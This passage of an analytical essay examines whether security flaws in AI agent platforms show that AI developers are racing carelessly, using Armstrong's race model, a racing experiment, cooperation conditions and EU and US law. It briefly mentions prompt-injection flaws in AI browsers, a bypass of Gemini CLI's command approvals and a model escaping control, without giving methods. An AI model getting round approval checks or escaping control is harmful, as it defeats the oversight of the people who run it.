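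In this example, the claim that all competitors would prefer general caution holds at enmity 0.5 but fails at enmity 1. At enmity 0.5, full precautions by both teams would give the leader 1 instead of the 0.4 it gets in the race, and the other team 0.5 instead of 0.2. At enmity 1, a developer thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe, so the trailing team gets 0 either way and has no reason to prefer general caution.

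The size of the lead varies by chance, so the table gives the average chance of disaster. It uses the paper's formulas for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, teams are safest when they can't tell how close their rivals are, because they then gain less from cutting precautions. With five fully informed teams, the risk at enmity 1 rises to 83%. The risk falls when skill matters more. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, two fully informed teams at enmity 1 face a risk of 23%, because cutting corners can seldom make up for a gap in skill.

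All these figures follow from the model's assumptions, and Armstrong and colleagues did not fit the model to any real race. The model can show how competition might reduce safety, but not how much competition has reduced it anywhere.

### Which assumptions fit software bugs?

The model fits agent platforms poorly. In the model, precautions always slow a developer down, but most of the ones missing from these platforms were quick to add. Leaving them out makes a product easier to try, which can help it beat a rival, but it doesn't save months of work, as skipping precautions does in the race argument.

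The model also ends with one winner and one outcome, whereas a software maker can release a flawed version, learn about the flaw and publish a repair, as ServiceNow did within a week. A repair doesn't recover stolen keys, but it protects customers from later attacks that use the same flaw.

In the model, a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone, so even a selfish team has some reason to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model in which unsafe developers save money and move faster but bear the risk themselves. When an agent platform ships without a login, most of the harm falls on its customers. Real software makers therefore have less reason to be careful than the developers in either model. Anderson makes a similar economic argument about insecure software.

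In Armstrong's model, teams that lose the race also do no harm, but in practice any software can harm the people who still use it. Attackers got into a university network through MONAI Label, a little-known program that was not ahead in any race.

Being able to repair a bug makes carelessness less harmful, but passing the harm to customers makes it more tempting. We therefore can't tell from the number of bugs how the same companies would behave if a mistake were permanent and hurt them too.

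### If they skip the cheap precautions, will they skip the costly ones?

One argument for treating the bugs as evidence about a race is that a company that skips login checks under pressure will presumably skip safety work on a powerful model too. A login check is easy to add, and programmers know that it works, whereas safety work can take months, and nobody can be sure that it has succeeded.

Defenders of the companies can reply that the companies accept only failures they can repair. Releasing a chatbot connector early and fixing its bugs later can be sensible, and the same managers may be far more careful about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

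The reply assumes that somebody weighed the risk and decided to accept it. That may be true of Langflow's automatic login, which the developers warned about in their own description. But it is hard to believe that anyone at ServiceNow chose to give every customer the same secret because the company could replace it later. An oversight like this gives no assurance that companies will avoid permanent failures, because they can overlook those too.

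Another weakness of the reply is that some companies do ship flaws they can't fully repair. Perplexity and OpenAI, for example, released AI browsers that were vulnerable to prompt injection. But a company can still withdraw a browser or limit what it may do, which it could not do with a model that had escaped its control.

The original argument is weak because even careful companies ship bugs. The way a company responds to a flaw is usually better evidence of carelessness than the flaw itself. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 90% of careless large companies and 60% of careful ones would disclose at least one missing login in a given year. Someone who starts with even odds that a company is careless should raise the probability only to 60% after one such disclosure. Now suppose half of careless companies but only a tenth of careful ones would leave a dangerous default in place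 for a year after a warning. Seeing a company do this should raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

Security and model safety are also often handled by different people, with different budgets and managers. Careless companies can improve, as Microsoft did when it made security a higher priority after its embarrassments with Windows, though the 2002 memo announcing the change took years to have much effect.

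### Old bugs at the frontier laboratories

The race argument is mainly about frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. They have made old mistakes too, and not only in Anthropic's example tool servers:

- In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found a database of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek open to the internet without a login. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it.
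- An employee of xAI published an access key to the company's models on GitHub. GitGuardian warned the employee in early March 2025, but the key still worked at the end of April.
- In June 2025 Anthropic fixed a missing login in the add-ons that connect Claude Code to code editors (CVE-2025-52882, severity 8.8). A malicious web page could have reached the program on a developer's computer.
- In the same month, the security company Tracebit found a way around the command approvals in Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, two days after its launch. Google released a fix about a month after the launch.

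These cases fit the companies' reply fairly well, because most of the repairs took a month or less. The xAI key is the exception. Replacing it would have taken minutes, but the warning doesn't seem to have reached anyone who acted on it.

Four cases that outsiders found can't show how often such flaws occur, and they are weak evidence of how the laboratories treat the safety of their models. A better test would compare each laboratory's security record with how well it kept its public safety promises. If the laboratories that repaired bugs slowly also broke more promises, the way a laboratory handles bugs would be a useful warning sign. There are only a handful of laboratories, though, so even a strong pattern could be a coincidence.

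### An experiment on racing

Direct evidence on how people behave in technology races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people and had each repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

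Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose the unsafe option half the time would face a 30% risk.

The data did not support the study's preregistered predictions. Players chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Players' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

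Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. Other things being equal, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just made one. Players who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but in the fullest analysis the main effect of race position was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). They chose these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test the effect.

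The experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not whether competition makes them less careful, because every player was in a race and there was no comparison group without a rival. The players were also individuals, without a company's engineers, lawyers or customers, and they risked only their own winnings.

The imitation result does bear on agent platforms. If one popular product drops its login to make the first hour of use easier, rival developers may feel free to do the same. That would support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection that one developer's racing provokes others to race. But imitation can also encourage safety, since players often switched to safe development after a rival chose it.

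### Agreements between developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate. Four of them change a score in the table of careful and careless companies.

| Condition | Meaning | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | None |
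| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | The 3 rises |
| Low exposure | Being the only careful company costs less | The 0 rises |
| Low advantage | Being the only careless company pays less | The 4 falls |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both are careless | The 1 falls |

If the payoff for being careless against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2, a company that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. A company that expects its rival to be careless still does best by being careless, because it gets 1 instead of 0, so each company's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to be careful. Being careful becomes the best choice whatever the rival does only if the payoff for being careful against a careless rival also rises from 0 to above 1.

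An agreement to ship every agent platform with login turned on by default would easily meet these conditions. The work takes days, so a company that complied while a rival didn't would lose little. Anyone could also install the rival's product and check whether it complied. The foundation that now runs MCP already brings competing companies together and could propose such a rule.

An agreement on the safety of powerful models would be much harder to reach than one on login security. Safety work may take months, and outsiders can't easily see how a company trained or tested a model. A successful agreement on logins would therefore be weak evidence that developers could agree on model safety, though it might help them build trust.

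*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also recommends correcting mistaken beliefs, such as that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks. Another mistake is focusing too much on beating the rival when both could gain. Correcting that one would lower enmity in Armstrong's model, where halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubled the level of safety the leader could maintain.

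### Buyers who ask for audits

Buyers can lower the reward for carelessness without any agreement between developers. A company choosing an agent platform could refuse any product without an independent audit, or require by contract that the login be on by default and that each installation have its own secret. An audit also gives buyers a judgment of security that they can't make themselves. Small customers could share one audit, since a missing login would affect them all in the same way.

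This works for products that companies buy, but many of the platforms with the worst flaws are free, and data science teams can install them without signing a contract. The companies that use them could pay for audits together, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), European governments will soon have to consider a product's security, including how well its maker handles vulnerabilities, when they buy software that the law covers. Other buyers can ask for more than the legal minimum.

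### The Cyber Resilience Act

The act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network and that companies supply commercially in the EU. These rules correspond closely to the flaws in agent platforms. Products must be secure by default, control who has access and have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. The only exception to the rule on defaults is for products that a maker tailors to a business customer, if both agree. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

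The rules take effect in stages:

- Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, along with severe security incidents, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. This duty covers products already on the market.
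- From December 11, 2027, most other rules apply, including the one on secure defaults. Products that reached the market before that date have to comply only if their makers change them substantially.

A platform released in 2026 with login turned off by default can therefore legally keep it that way for another year, and possibly longer if the maker changes the platform little.

The largest gap concerns cloud services. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance of July 27, explains that the act usually does not cover software that runs only on the maker's servers. It does cover remote functions that an installed product needs in order to work. The act would probably not cover Azure AI Foundry, the service with the missing login. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, regulates the security of cloud providers as organizations. The gap does less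 harm than it might because cloud providers can fix a flaw for all their customers at once.

The act does not apply to an open-source project as a product if nobody makes money from it. An organization, such as a foundation, that supports open-source software meant for commercial use is a "steward" and has lighter duties. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited flaws to the extent that they help develop the software. Regulators can't fine them. A company that charges for open-source software or uses it to sell something else has the same duties as any other maker.

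Orrick adds that a company offering almost identical free and paid versions has only a steward's duties for the free one, and that an individual who does the same has none. Many agent platforms are free, so this exemption could leave much of the problem unaddressed. However, a company that builds an open-source framework into a commercial product must check that component with due care. Many commercial users might then ask Langflow's maintainers for a safe default to meet their own legal duties.

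According to Orrick, makers must judge under the guidance whether a product is secure enough to meet the law's standard, and they cannot use their commercial strategy or costs as an excuse. The guidance is not binding, but it leaves makers little room to argue that they had to rush because a rival was about to launch.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if every team had to take full precautions, the order of the race would stay the same and the most capable team would still win. If the rule bound only the leader in the example with a 0.2 lead, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The act avoids part of this problem because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based.

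### Who pays when insecure software does harm?

The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes producers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 (corrected in May from December 9).

National parliaments have to write the directive into their own laws, so some details will differ between countries. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that by August 17, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had written it into law, while Germany, the Netherlands and six other countries had published bills.

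Several of the directive's rules would suit a case about an old bug. A producer can't escape liability through a contract clause, or reduce it on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, in countries that keep this defense, but that argument would be hopeless for a missing login. Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the producer may try to disprove it.

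The directive would nevertheless have little effect on most of the flaws in agent platforms. Only natural persons can claim, so a company could not claim if attackers wiped its database. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not professional data or property used only for work. It does not list leaks of private messages, although data protection law may help with those. It also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

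The table compares how the two laws apply to the main ways agent platforms reach their users. The examples show likely classifications, since no court has ruled on them.

| How users get the software | Example | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy it and run it themselves | ServiceNow on a customer's own servers | Full duties | Only for private losses |
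| They use it on the maker's servers | Azure AI Foundry | Usually none | Only for private losses |
| Free, with a foundation behind it | OpenClaw | Light duties, no fines | None if noncommercial |
| Free, from one unpaid developer | A small tool server | None | None |

At present, someone who loses family photos because of a flaw in a free agent may have no claim against its developers, while the buyer of a commercial agent with the same flaw would have one. OpenClaw's legal position could change if its enterprise edition brings in money.

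*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers split in October over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. A Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair for a missing login but less so for prompt injection, which no maker can yet fully prevent.

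### US state laws on frontier AI

The main US state laws on frontier AI do not cover ordinary bugs in agent platforms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers similar developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

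A small company that ships an agent gateway with no login is too small for these laws to cover, and the flaw falls far short of their definition of catastrophe. The laws come closest to ordinary security in California's requirement that large developers explain how they protect unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. A hardcoded password on the server that stores those weights would therefore matter under the law, though the same password in the company's chatbot probably would not.
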